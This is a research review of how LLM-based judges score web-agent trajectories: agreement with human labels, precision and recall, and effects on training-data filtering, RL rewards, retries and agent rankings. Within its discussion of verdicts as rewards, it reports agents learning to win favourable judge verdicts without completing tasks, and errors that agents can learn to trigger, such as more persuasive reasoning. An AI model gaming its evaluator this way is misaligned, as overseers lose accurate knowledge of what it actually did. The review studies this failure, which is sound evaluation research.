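| GPT-4o | +11.9 | +7.7 | −6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.5 | +9.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +13.1 | +19.3 | +1.1 |

The GPT-4o judge did not overestimate the GPT-4o agent the most on any benchmark, and it underestimated that agent on WorkArena++. The judge also read the agents' reasoning, so it could have favoured text in its own style. These results cover only one judging model, and some agents' failures may look more convincing than others'. Still, the judge's largest errors favoured the Qwen agent, which a preference for its own model can't explain.

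## Agreement and applicability on the same trajectories

In 2025, Xue and colleagues ran all four judges on the same attempts at the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, first with GPT-4o as the judging model and then with o4-mini. This is the most direct comparison available. The first table shows the percentage of attempts on which each judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with the human labels. "Claude 3.5" and "Claude 3.7" are the two versions of Claude Computer Use.

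| Agent | Autonomous Evaluation | AgentTrek | WebVoyager | WebJudge | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 84.7 | 73.0 | – | 86.7 | 69.3 |
| Agent-E | 85.0 | 64.3 | 75.3 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Browser Use | 76.0 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.7 | – | 74.0 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 75.5 | – | 72.0 | 79.1 | 43.7 |
| Operator | 71.7 | – | 76.7 | 81.8 | 38.7 |
| **Average** | 79.4 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 60.8 |

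The last column follows from the agents' human success rates. The second table shows the o4-mini results, which the team did not report for AgentTrek's judge.

| Agent | Autonomous Evaluation | WebVoyager | WebJudge | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 79.7 | – | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| Agent-E | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Browser Use | 86.0 | 79.0 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 89.7 |
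| Claude 3.7 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Operator | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| **Average** | 79.5 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

WebJudge has the highest average with either model, but the averages don't all cover the same agents.

### The empty cells

WebVoyager's judge needs a final response, so it has no score for SeeAct, which doesn't return one. AgentTrek's judge needs the agent's reasoning and has no score for Operator or either Claude agent. Autonomous Evaluation and WebJudge have scores for all six agents, WebVoyager for five and AgentTrek for three. These counts are a rough measure of applicability across agents, but not across websites, because all six agents worked on the same 136 websites.

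To rank all six agents with one judge, a researcher would have to choose Autonomous Evaluation or WebJudge. Using a second judge for the agents that the first doesn't cover wouldn't work well, because a difference between two agents' scores could then come from the judges.

Some of the gaps may depend on how the evaluators set up the agents. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu et al., 2026), a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, reports scores for the same kinds of pairing. It applies AgentTrek's judge to computer-use agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5, and WebVoyager's judge to SeeAct. These scores don't prove that each judge received all the input it was designed to read, since a model will return a verdict even if part of its prompt is empty.

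With GPT-4o, AgentTrek's judge agreed with humans on about 55% of attempts by each of those two computer-use agents, the same as for Browser Use. The empty cells in the 2025 results are therefore probably not cases where the judge does well.

### The two agents that every judge scored

Autonomous Evaluation's average includes Claude 3.7 and Operator, the agents on which it did worst with both models, while AgentTrek's leaves those agents out. Only Agent-E and Browser Use have scores from all four judges, so the fairest comparison uses those two.

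| Judge | Published average, GPT-4o | Agent-E and Browser Use, GPT-4o | Agent-E and Browser Use, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | 79.4% (six agents) | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| AgentTrek | 66.9% (three agents) | 63.8% | – |
| WebVoyager | 73.9% (five agents) | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% (six agents) | 83.7% | 87.8% |

The order stays the same. AgentTrek's judge loses three points because its best result was on SeeAct.

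With o4-mini, WebJudge's lead over Autonomous Evaluation shrinks from about six percentage points to about two, and two points is roughly 12 of 600 attempts. On these two agents, a judge that saw the action history and only the last screenshot did nearly as well as one that scored every screenshot and kept the relevant ones.

Most of WebJudge's advantage with o4-mini comes from the two stronger agents: it led Autonomous Evaluation by 14.3 points on Claude 3.7 and 10.4 points on Operator. Those agents succeeded about twice as often as the others, and Operator's attempts were very long, which hurts a judge that sees only the last page. Agents have improved since 2025, so the results on Claude 3.7 and Operator probably better indicate how the judges would compare on current agents.

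### A judge that always answers "failure"

AgentTrek's judge agreed with humans on 66.9% of attempts by its three agents. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed on 70.4%. AgentTrek's judge beat this baseline by 3.7 points on SeeAct, but fell below it by 7.7 points on Agent-E and 6.7 points on Browser Use.

AgentTrek's verdicts may still have been useful. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, and a judge passes all 30 successes and half of the 70 failures. It agrees with the humans on 65 attempts, while a judge that failed every attempt would agree on 70. But 46% of the attempts it passes are real successes, compared with 30% of all attempts, so a pass is still some evidence of success. AgentTrek's lenient prompt could easily cause its judge to pass failed attempts like this.

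On the weaker agents, WebVoyager's judge agreed with the labels only slightly more often than a constant verdict of "failure" would. With GPT-4o, its margin was 3.3 points on Agent-E, 1.3 on Browser Use and 3.0 on Claude 3.5. Claude 3.7 and Operator succeeded more often than they failed, so the constant verdict for them is "success", which agrees with the labels 56.3% and 61.3% of the time. The judge beat those figures by more than 15 points. This pattern would be expected from a judge that marks too many failures as successes, since a stronger agent produces fewer failures for it to mark wrongly.

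Xue and colleagues also report the success rate WebJudge assigned to each agent, so we can calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. With o4-mini, kappa is 0.74 for Browser Use and between 0.65 and 0.67 for the other five agents. WebJudge's percentage agreement was lowest on Claude 3.7 and Operator, but its kappa for them is about the same as for SeeAct and Agent-E. The percentages are lower mainly because a mixed record of successes and failures is harder to match by chance.

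### Why the original scores were higher

WebVoyager reported 85.3% agreement for its judge, and AgentTrek reported 84.0% for its own. With GPT-4o on Online-Mind2Web, average agreement was 73.9% for WebVoyager's judge and 66.9% for AgentTrek's.

Different success rates can't explain this. The success rates that the older judges assigned aren't in the paper, so their kappa is unknown, but it has an upper limit. When most attempts fail, a given agreement rate yields the highest kappa if every error is a false positive. WebVoyager's judge disagreed with the humans on 28.7% of Browser Use's attempts. If all of these were false positives, it passed 58.7% of the attempts, chance agreement was 46.5%, and

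κ = (0.713 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) = 0.46.

The same calculation gives limits between 0.46 and 0.56 for the five agents, using false negatives instead of false positives for the two stronger ones. The original test gave 0.70. For AgentTrek's judge, the limits are 0.35 to 0.49, compared with an estimated 0.65 to 0.68 on its own data. Both judges therefore did worse on Online-Mind2Web, even after correcting for chance.

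The judging model is unlikely to be the cause. WebVoyager's judge reached a kappa of 0.72 with GPT-4o in the original test, slightly higher than with GPT-4V. AgentTrek's judge used GPT-4o in both studies.

The tasks and agents differed a great deal. WebVoyager's tasks cover only 15 websites, and its agent could take at most 15 steps. Operator's success rate was similar to that agent's (61.3% and 59.1%), but the judge's agreement with humans was almost nine points lower on Operator's much longer attempts. Length doesn't fully explain the lower agreement, because the judge agreed with humans on only 75.3% of the attempts by Agent-E, which could take at most 25 steps.

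The human labels also followed different standards. WebVoyager's judge received the final response, which the Online-Mind2Web annotators didn't see. AgentTrek's judge could pass an attempt that left out a final save, while Xue and colleagues count an attempt as failed if the agent didn't click "Submit". AgentTrek's original test also used an agent that followed tutorials, and its final set of 558 attempts may have been easier to judge. No one has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

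### From GPT-4o to o4-mini

Switching each judge's model to o4-mini, with its inputs unchanged, raised average agreement by 4.8 points for WebVoyager's judge, 2.1 for WebJudge and 0.1 for Autonomous Evaluation.

The last figure combines large changes in both directions. Autonomous Evaluation gained ten points on Browser Use but lost five on SeeAct and 7.5 on Claude 3.7. All three judges improved by roughly eight to ten points on Browser Use. Self-preference doesn't readily explain the lower scores with GPT-4o. Browser Use, SeeAct and Agent-E all ran on the same version of GPT-4o as the first set of judges, but Autonomous Evaluation and WebJudge showed no similar improvement on SeeAct and Agent-E.

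The model also affected how strict the verdicts were. WebJudge gave every agent a higher success rate than the human annotators did when it used GPT-4o, and a lower one when it used o4-mini. The average gap from the human rates was 7.8 points with GPT-4o and 3.8 with o4-mini. Random variation is unlikely to explain the change, because when Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the success rates averaged only 1.1 points.

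On the two agents that every judge scored, changing the model raised agreement by four to six points. Among the three judges tested with both models, the best and worst differed by eight to ten points when they used the same model. A judge's inputs and prompt together therefore made more difference than the choice between these two models.

The official leaderboard's rules are still based on these results. OSU NLP asks developers to run WebJudge with o4-mini and to leave the agent's final response out of the action history. Otherwise, a judge that doesn't take the response as input could still receive it through the last action.

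### Reruns with newer models

Dong and colleagues tested the four judges on attempts by five agents and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judging model. Average agreement with humans was as follows.

| Judge | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | 66.9% | 70.3% | 75.9% |
| AgentTrek | 55.5% | – | 62.7% |
| WebVoyager | 65.2% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| WebJudge | 71.2% | 75.1% | 81.0% |

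WebJudge again came first with every model, and AgentTrek's judge came last wherever it was tested. Here, though, switching from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 7 to 12 points. The three judges other than WebJudge were only 5 or 6 points apart with any one model, so the model now matters more than the design when choosing among them.

AgentTrek's judge is the exception. Even with Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with humans less often than any of the other judges did with GPT-4o. The stronger model didn't make up for the judge's limited evidence, its lenient prompt, or both.

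WebVoyager's judge gained the most and overtook Autonomous Evaluation. This is consistent with newer models processing long series of screenshots better, although the lead is only 1.2 points.

Agents fail most of the tasks in *WebRetriever*, so an evaluator that always answered "failure" would often agree with humans. It would agree 69.9% of the time on navigation tasks with written instructions for the agent and 78.0% on those without, but the agreement table doesn't show which set it covers. WebJudge with Sonnet 4.5 beats both figures, WebVoyager's judge and Autonomous Evaluation beat only the lower one, and AgentTrek's judge beats neither. On SeeAct's attempts, always answering "failure" would score 82.9% or 90.8%, depending on the set, and none of the four judges reaches even the lower figure.

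Dong and colleagues also built a judge, NavEval. It reads the actions and the last screenshot, as Autonomous Evaluation does, plus the network requests, which are the messages the browser sends to the website when someone searches or applies a filter. With GPT-4o, NavEval agreed with humans on 86.4% of attempts by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 67.8% for Autonomous Evaluation. The prompts differ too, but a gap of nearly 19 points suggests that the requests are very useful. In the failed pajamas run, they would probably have shown that the browser never sent Macy's a request for items under $40.

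Relying on network requests limits which agents can be evaluated. Evaluators can record these requests if they run the browser themselves, as Dong and colleagues did, but not for an agent such as Operator that runs in its developer's remote browser.

NavEval with Sonnet 4.5 also reached 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web for the same three agents. The scores listed for the older judges are identical to those from 2025, so those judges weren't retested. NavEval needs network requests as input, which none of the 2025 judges used, so its score probably comes from new attempts by the agents. Its ten-point lead over WebJudge may therefore reflect different attempts and labels as well as a better judge.

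Running a judge on a newer model doesn't always improve its agreement with humans. *Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 tasks that begin with a first-person video. In one, the agent has to look up the toaster from the video on Amazon and eBay and find which one sells it for less. WebVoyager's judge agreed with humans on 74.7% of attempts when it ran on GPT-4o, but on 70.7% when it ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. WebJudge's agreement fell from 78.4% to 76.1% with the same change of model.

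Neither judge received the video, so neither could check whether the agent had found the right toaster. Yu and colleagues then added the relevant part of the video to WebJudge's input, and agreement rose to 84.0% with GPT-4o and 80.8% with Gemini. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a single input, and adding the video affected agreement more than the choice between the two models did.

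WebJudge's lead also depends on the model and the labels. Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with GPT-5.2 on 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts by Fara-7B. Each judge agreed with the labels on 74% of the attempts, while always answering "failure" would have agreed on 84%. On their 140 in-house attempts, WebVoyager's judge agreed on 70% and WebJudge on 64%. These labels took the agent's answer into account, which favours a judge that takes that answer as input.

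WebJudge's method can also work with an open-weight model. *StructAgent* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B in a judge of the same type, which agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 Mind2Web examples (86.0%). WebJudge with o4-mini reached 85.7% agreement on a different set of attempts.

### Inputs, prompts and the team behind the test

The four judges differ in their prompts as well as their inputs, so when one does better, either could be the reason. WebJudge also works in several stages, so its results can't show what the action history or the selected screenshots contribute on their own.

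AgentTrek's low score is especially hard to interpret because it is unclear whether Xue and colleagues gave its judge screenshots. If they did, missing images can't explain the score, and the lenient prompt becomes a more likely cause.

Changing only the prompt can change the verdicts a great deal. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same records from AgentRewardBench under two rules. Under one, the judges decided whether the task had probably succeeded. Under the other, they decided whether the record supported that conclusion. The evidence, task criteria and answer format were the same.

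When a model called Astra judged records that included the last screenshot, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's success rate was 26.7% under the first rule and 14.5% under the second. The Qwen2.5-VL agent's rate fell from 18.3% to 13.2%. Claude's lead therefore shrank from 8.3 points to 1.3 on the same trajectories.

Across three judging models, the stricter rule lowered success rates by 5 to 12 points. Wang and colleagues also gave two of the models up to two earlier screenshots, which changed the rates by no more than 3.5 points. In this experiment, the wording of the question mattered more than the extra images. The judges already had every action and the agent's reasoning, so screenshots might matter more to a judge without that information. Some individual verdicts also changed in opposite directions, offsetting each other in the overall rates.

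WebJudge's own developers ran the 2025 comparison, which may have favoured it. The annotators used the same inputs as WebJudge, and WebJudge's prompt included examples of errors from the benchmark. *WebRetriever* and *Ego2Web* each ranked its own judge first, and WebJudge highest among the older judges it tested. Neither had an obvious reason to favour WebJudge over the other older judges, and their tasks weren't the ones its prompt was written for, so its lead in 2025 can't be entirely the result of a favourable test.

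To isolate the effect of an input, researchers need to change it while keeping the prompt and the attempts the same. Wang and colleagues did this for a few attempts. One task required the agent to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent chose the second product in the first row, and the Claude agent chose the correct one. Given the original record, Astra passed both attempts under the lenient rule and neither under the strict one. After the researchers added text linking each position to its product and the page it opened, Astra passed only the Claude agent's attempt under both rules. Earlier screenshots alone left the position unclear because that part of the page was off screen.

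## Precision, recall and the use made of the verdict

Which judge is better depends on how people use its verdicts. An agreement rate counts a failure marked as a success and a success marked as a failure equally, but one usually does more harm than the other. Marking a failure as a success does more harm when a researcher is collecting training data, while marking a success as a failure does more harm when an agent retries its failed tasks.

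### Precision and recall on AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues measured precision and recall for several judges, and Xue and colleagues later added WebJudge. The test set has 1,106 attempts, and the published recall figures imply that 295 of them succeeded. The last two columns follow from these numbers.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Successes recognised (of 295) | Failures passed (of 811) |
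|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 165 | 32 |
| Autonomous Evaluation, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 211 | 101 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 243 | 220 |
| GPT-4o judge, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 245 | 106 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 210 | 75 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 141 | 31 |

In NNetNav's judge, one model compares the accessibility trees of successive pages and summarises what changed. A second model rates the attempt from 1 to 5 based on these summaries rather than the pages themselves, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as success. The judge passed more than a quarter of the failed attempts and did no better than the crude rule of passing every attempt the agent ended itself. The underlying model doesn't seem to be the reason, because a simpler judge designed by Lù and colleagues reached a precision of 67.7% with the same model,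 Llama 3.3. That judge received the final accessibility tree and the agent's actions and reasoning.

Autonomous Evaluation and WebJudge with o4-mini each made 185 errors, so both agreed with the experts 83.3% of the time. But 101 of Autonomous Evaluation's errors were failed attempts that it judged successful, compared with 31 of WebJudge's.

To choose between judges, suppose that passing a failure costs *c* times as much as rejecting a success. The total cost is then

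missed successes + *c* × passed failures.

By this measure, the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree is the best of the five judges when *c* is below about 1.1. WebJudge with GPT-4o is best between 1.1 and 1.6, and WebJudge with o4-mini is best above that. A fairly small change in *c* can therefore change which judge is best.

The hand-written rules recognised 24 more successes than WebJudge with o4-mini and wrongly passed only one more failure. WebJudge's advantage is that nobody has to write a test for each task.

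Its precision with o4-mini is high, but its results also differ between kinds of task. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, its precision was 100%, but it appears to have passed only two attempts, judging by the recall figures. On the long business tasks of WorkArena++, it recognised only 9 of 52 successes.

WebJudge was more precise with o4-mini than with GPT-4o, but worse at estimating success rates. Its estimates differed from the experts' rates by an average of 10.5 points with o4-mini and 5.9 with GPT-4o. With o4-mini, it rejected many successful runs and accepted too few failed ones to offset them, so its estimates were too low. On Online-Mind2Web, however, its estimates were closer to the experts' rates with o4-mini than with GPT-4o.

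### Selecting attempts for training

When a judge filters training data, rejecting a successful attempt only makes the dataset smaller, but accepting a failed one gives the agent a mistake to imitate. In one attempt in AgentRewardBench, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge stated that it had purchased them. An agent trained on this example would learn to stop before paying.

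About 30% of the attempts that the GPT-4o judge passed were failures. Lù and colleagues conclude that precision this low severely limits a judge's usefulness for filtering. WebJudge with o4-mini lowers the share of failures among passed attempts to 18%, but it misses so many successes that a researcher would need about 1.7 times as many attempts to collect the same number of good examples. The resulting dataset would also contain very few business tasks like those in WorkArena++.

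Even an imperfect filter can help. Pan and colleagues had a phone agent, CogAgent, make 737 attempts at 80 iPhone tasks. Their judge read captions of the screenshots and scored every step. They trained the agent only on the steps that the judge scored as progress, then tested it on 52 other tasks. They repeated the method with a different agent on Android.

| Training | iPhone tasks completed (of 52) | Android tasks completed (of 96) |
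|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 |
| All of the agent's own steps | 11 | 18.9 |
| Only steps the judge approved | 14 | 26.0 |

The middle row separates the filter's effect from that of extra training. On iPhones, the filter accounts for three of the six additional tasks, a small difference from one experiment. The Android result is stronger, because the filter accounts for about seven of the 11 additional tasks and the figures are averages over three training runs. People who checked 50 of the iPhone judge's step verdicts agreed with 43.

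Human demonstrations may also need filtering. Pan and colleagues found that people had failed the task in about 36% of the recordings they examined from a widely used Android dataset, often by stopping early or doing the wrong task.

Other evidence suggests that strict filtering can remove too much. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* started with 150,000 attempts and kept only examples that two judging models accepted. About 16,000 attempts met every requirement of their task. Another 49,000 or so met only some, so the researchers cut them off at their best point and, where necessary, rewrote the task to match what the agent had achieved. For example, they removed the number of guests from a search for a hotel in New Orleans for three people.

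An agent trained only on the complete successes solved 25.0% of the test tasks. Adding the partial successes raised this to 29.9%, and training that drew on all the attempts, including failures, reached 29.4%. The differences amount to about six of 120 tasks, and the larger datasets may have helped simply because they were larger. A failed booking attempt can still contain many correct steps, so training on a failure that the evaluator wrongly passed may do less harm than the word "failure" suggests.

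The same study found that its judge passed too many runs when it read the action history. If the history included typing "New York" into a field, the judge often treated the text as accepted by the page. The researchers therefore favour the URL and the page contents for evaluation. But WebJudge with o4-mini also reads the action history, and it was the most precise judge on AgentRewardBench. Its prompt requires a visible effect for each action, which probably limits this problem. For filtering, the evidence favours inputs that show whether an action worked, such as the page after the action. However, none of these experiments trained otherwise identical agents on data selected by judges that read different inputs.

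### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge's errors therefore change how the agent behaves.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent this way on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. Their judge reads the task, the final response, recent screenshots, the actions and short messages describing how the page changed after each action. These messages can report that scrolling failed or that the text in a field differs from what the agent typed. In the failed pajamas run, a message like this might have shown that the click on "Under $40" had no effect.

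The method compares several attempts at the same task. If *R*ᵢ is the judge's score for attempt *i*, the attempt's weight in training is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

The method discards a group of attempts if all their scores are the same. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail. A perfect judge gives each of them 0, so the group has no effect. If the judge wrongly gives one attempt a 1, that attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4, so this one false positive strongly encourages the model to repeat a mistake. When only one attempt at a hard task succeeds, a false negative can leave every score at 0, and the method then discards the group.

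Yang and colleagues compared three judging models. GPT-4.1 worked well but cost about $545 per training run, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. Agents averaged a 68.4% success rate on three benchmarks when trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3% with the smaller model. With an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B model as the judge, however, the agent learned to get favorable verdicts without completing the tasks, so its training scores rose while its success rate in separate evaluations ended up much lower.

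The trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out attempts. This is a good result, since the published F1 implies that always answering "success" would have agreed on 60–70%. But it measures agreement with another model, so any mistake that GPT-4.1 makes consistently would count as correct. In *Weblica* (2026), a GPT-4o judge that reads the actions and screenshots served as both a reward and a filter for training data. It agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the remaining 12% were false positives.

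It is also uncertain whether false positives are always worse in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with noisy scores and summarise the noise in one number,

*J* = recall − false-positive rate.

In their model, errors mainly slow learning as long as *J* is above zero. On AgentRewardBench, *J* is about 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree and 0.44 for WebJudge with o4-mini. By this measure, the GPT-4o judge would train an agent faster, even though it is less precise.

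Experiments on coding tasks also found no clear advantage for precision. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to scores from unit tests. With 5% false negatives and 50% false positives, the best score during training was 0.878, and with the two rates swapped it was 0.896. With both at 50%, it fell to 0.781. The paper does not treat the small difference between the first two results as evidence that precision is generally preferable.

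These results assume random errors, but a judge of web agents makes systematic ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect scoring, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the agent can learn to trigger make learning stall or collapse. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts may not reveal the second kind of error. In one case the review describes, the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger.

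This is a reason for caution about using reasoning and final responses as input, because the agent writes both and can learn to make them more persuasive. It has less control over what a website displays. But the two successful judges in *OpenWebRL* also received the final response, so including it doesn't by itself make training fail. All three judges presumably received the same inputs, which suggests that the difference came from the quality of the judging model. Yang and colleagues did not vary the judge's inputs.

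Requiring several verdicts to agree can reduce false positives. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, a system that accepts an attempt only if repeated judgements of its screenshots are unanimous. The survey still counts a judge's robustness under long training as an unsolved problem.

### Deciding whether to try again

An agent can also use a judge while it works, and retry whenever the judge rejects an attempt. Pan and colleagues' Reflexion tests on WebArena allowed up to three rounds of retries. With their GPT-4V judge, the agent's success rate rose from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. With the cheaper judge, which used captions and the open-weight model Mixtral, the relative gain was 16%.

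In preliminary tests, false negatives did more damage than false positives. If the judge passes a failed attempt, the agent loses a chance to fix it, but the result is no worse than without a judge. If the judge rejects a successful attempt, the agent has to start again and nearly always fails. The judge's note on what went wrong may also lead the agent to correct a mistake it never made.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks, and one retry fixes 10% of real failures but spoils every success that the judge rejected. If *R* is the judge's recall and *F* its false-positive rate, the success rate changes by

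0.1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) − *p*(1 − *R*).

The table applies this to two judges, using their error rates on AgentRewardBench.

| Judge | Agent that succeeds on 15.6% of tasks | Agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | +4.7 points | −6.7 points |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.0 points | −27.5 points |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on its exact value. A strict judge is a poor choice for retries, and the problem grows as agents improve, because a better agent has more successes to lose. The gain Pan and colleagues measured came from a weak agent and may not carry over to current ones.

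*E-valuator* (2025) addresses this error for agents in general. It turns a judge's scores into alarms and limits the probability that a successful run triggers one.

For retries, the evidence favours inputs that help a judge recognise successes. WebVoyager's judge recognised more successes when it received every screenshot, and several judges recognised more with the accessibility tree. A developer who runs the agent can usually supply both. But Pan and colleagues changed both the judging model and the form of the page evidence, and they did not compare retries in which the same judge received different inputs.

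### Ranking agents

A judge can be wrong often and still rank agents correctly, provided that it makes the same errors with each of them. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the judge reports

*q* = *Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*).

When a judge has the same recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* for two agents, the difference between their reported success rates is *R* − *F* times the true difference. With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, agents that succeed on 50% and 40% of tasks get scores of 45% and 40%, which halves the better agent's lead. If the judge passes 30% of the weaker agent's failures instead of 20%, that agent scores 46% and moves ahead.

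The WebArena results from AgentRewardBench include a case of each kind. The table shows each agent's success rate in percent, with agents named after their models.

| Evaluator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 55.1 | 42.3 | 33.3 | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-4o judge, accessibility tree | 64.1 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 52.6 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 6.5 |
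| WebJudge, o4-mini | 33.3 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 10.9 |

The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree and WebJudge with o4-mini have almost the same average gap. The GPT-4o judge ranks Qwen above GPT-4o because it overestimates Qwen by far the most. WebJudge keeps the experts' order but reduces Claude's lead over GPT-4o from 12.8 points to 1.2, a difference of one attempt, so that order could easily have changed by chance.

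Giving the judge another input can also change agents' measured success rates unequally, even when the agents' behavior stays the same. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation*, the judge normally received the last screenshot and the URL. When it also received the action history, Claude Computer Use's success rate rose from 16.8% to 21.8%, and that of a Llama-based agent rose from 22.5% to 23.3%. This reduced the Llama agent's lead from 5.7 points to 1.5.

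A judge's error rate can also appear to differ between agents because some of the reference verdicts are wrong. Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier's verdicts to check the Online-Mind2Web judge, which appeared to pass 23% of the failures by Fara-7B and 49% of those by an agent built on GPT-5. But the GPT-5 agent has more real successes for the verifier to reject wrongly. At the verifier's error rates on 106 human-labelled attempts, about 40% of the GPT-5 agent's supposed failures would be real successes, compared with 5% of Fara-7B's. This could explain most of the difference.

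Inputs that every agent supplies in a similar form, usually screenshots, are better suited to ranking agents. Actions are nearly as widely available, but their format varies. Comparing inputs for ranking would require error rates for each agent with each input, which published results rarely give.

### The case for human annotation

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people score web agents until an automatic judge has been validated more rigorously. It points out that leading agents may differ by only a few percentage points, whereas the best automatic judges for WebVoyager disagree with people in 20–40% of cases.

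The source cited for this range, a study by Xue and colleagues, only partly supports it. WebVoyager's judge disagreed with people on 18–29% of attempts, depending on the agent and the judging model. Only AgentTrek's judge came close to 40%, with 37% on Browser Use. WebJudge with o4-mini disagreed on 11–18%, so the study already included a judge below the range.

The 20–40% range is too high for the best newer judges and too low for some combinations of judge and data. The Universal Verifier disagreed with people on 12% of one set of attempts and 19% of another, and *Weblica*'s judge disagreed on 12%. On the set where the Universal Verifier's figure was 12%, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o disagreed on 52% and WebJudge with GPT-5.2 on 26%. Even a 12% disagreement rate is too high to separate two agents that differ by three points, unless the judge's errors affect both equally.

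Akkil and colleagues make the stronger argument that partial human checks can make a score less accurate. Browser Use's developers had an automatic judge score their agent on WebVoyager and then reviewed only the attempts it marked as "failure" or "unknown". Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed, and a judge passes 50 of them plus ten failed attempts. Its total of 60 is correct because the errors cancel out. If people then review the rejected attempts and restore the ten missed successes, the total rises to 70, which is ten too high even though the review corrected half the errors.

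*RMSWeb* (2026), which trains a web agent with reinforcement learning, shows a similar bias. It re-examined every attempt that Fara's own judge had marked as a failure and found successes the judge had missed, some because the evidence was in screenshots the judge hadn't kept or in page text it couldn't read. *RMSWeb* then switched to a judge that reads page text. The missed successes were a real problem, but reviewing only the attempts marked as failures can't show how many failed attempts either judge marks as successes.

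Human scoring also depends on clear tasks. Akkil and colleagues rewrote WebVoyager as 535 tasks that name the required website, set dates relative to the day of the test and include written success criteria. Their annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. Clearer tasks would probably help an automatic judge too, but the study did not test one.

Operator succeeded on 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The new benchmark replaces easy tasks with harder ones and fails an agent that uses the wrong website, and Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's evaluation method as unknown. The gap therefore doesn't show that an automatic judge inflated the earlier score.

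A cheaper option is to have people label a random sample of each agent's attempts, including both those the judge passed and those it rejected. The sample gives estimates of *R* and *F* for that agent, and the corrected success rate is

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

With a recall (*R*) of 70% and a false-positive rate (*F*) of 20%, a reported rate of 45% is corrected to 50%. The correction is only as reliable as the sample, and it becomes unstable when *R* and *F* are close together.
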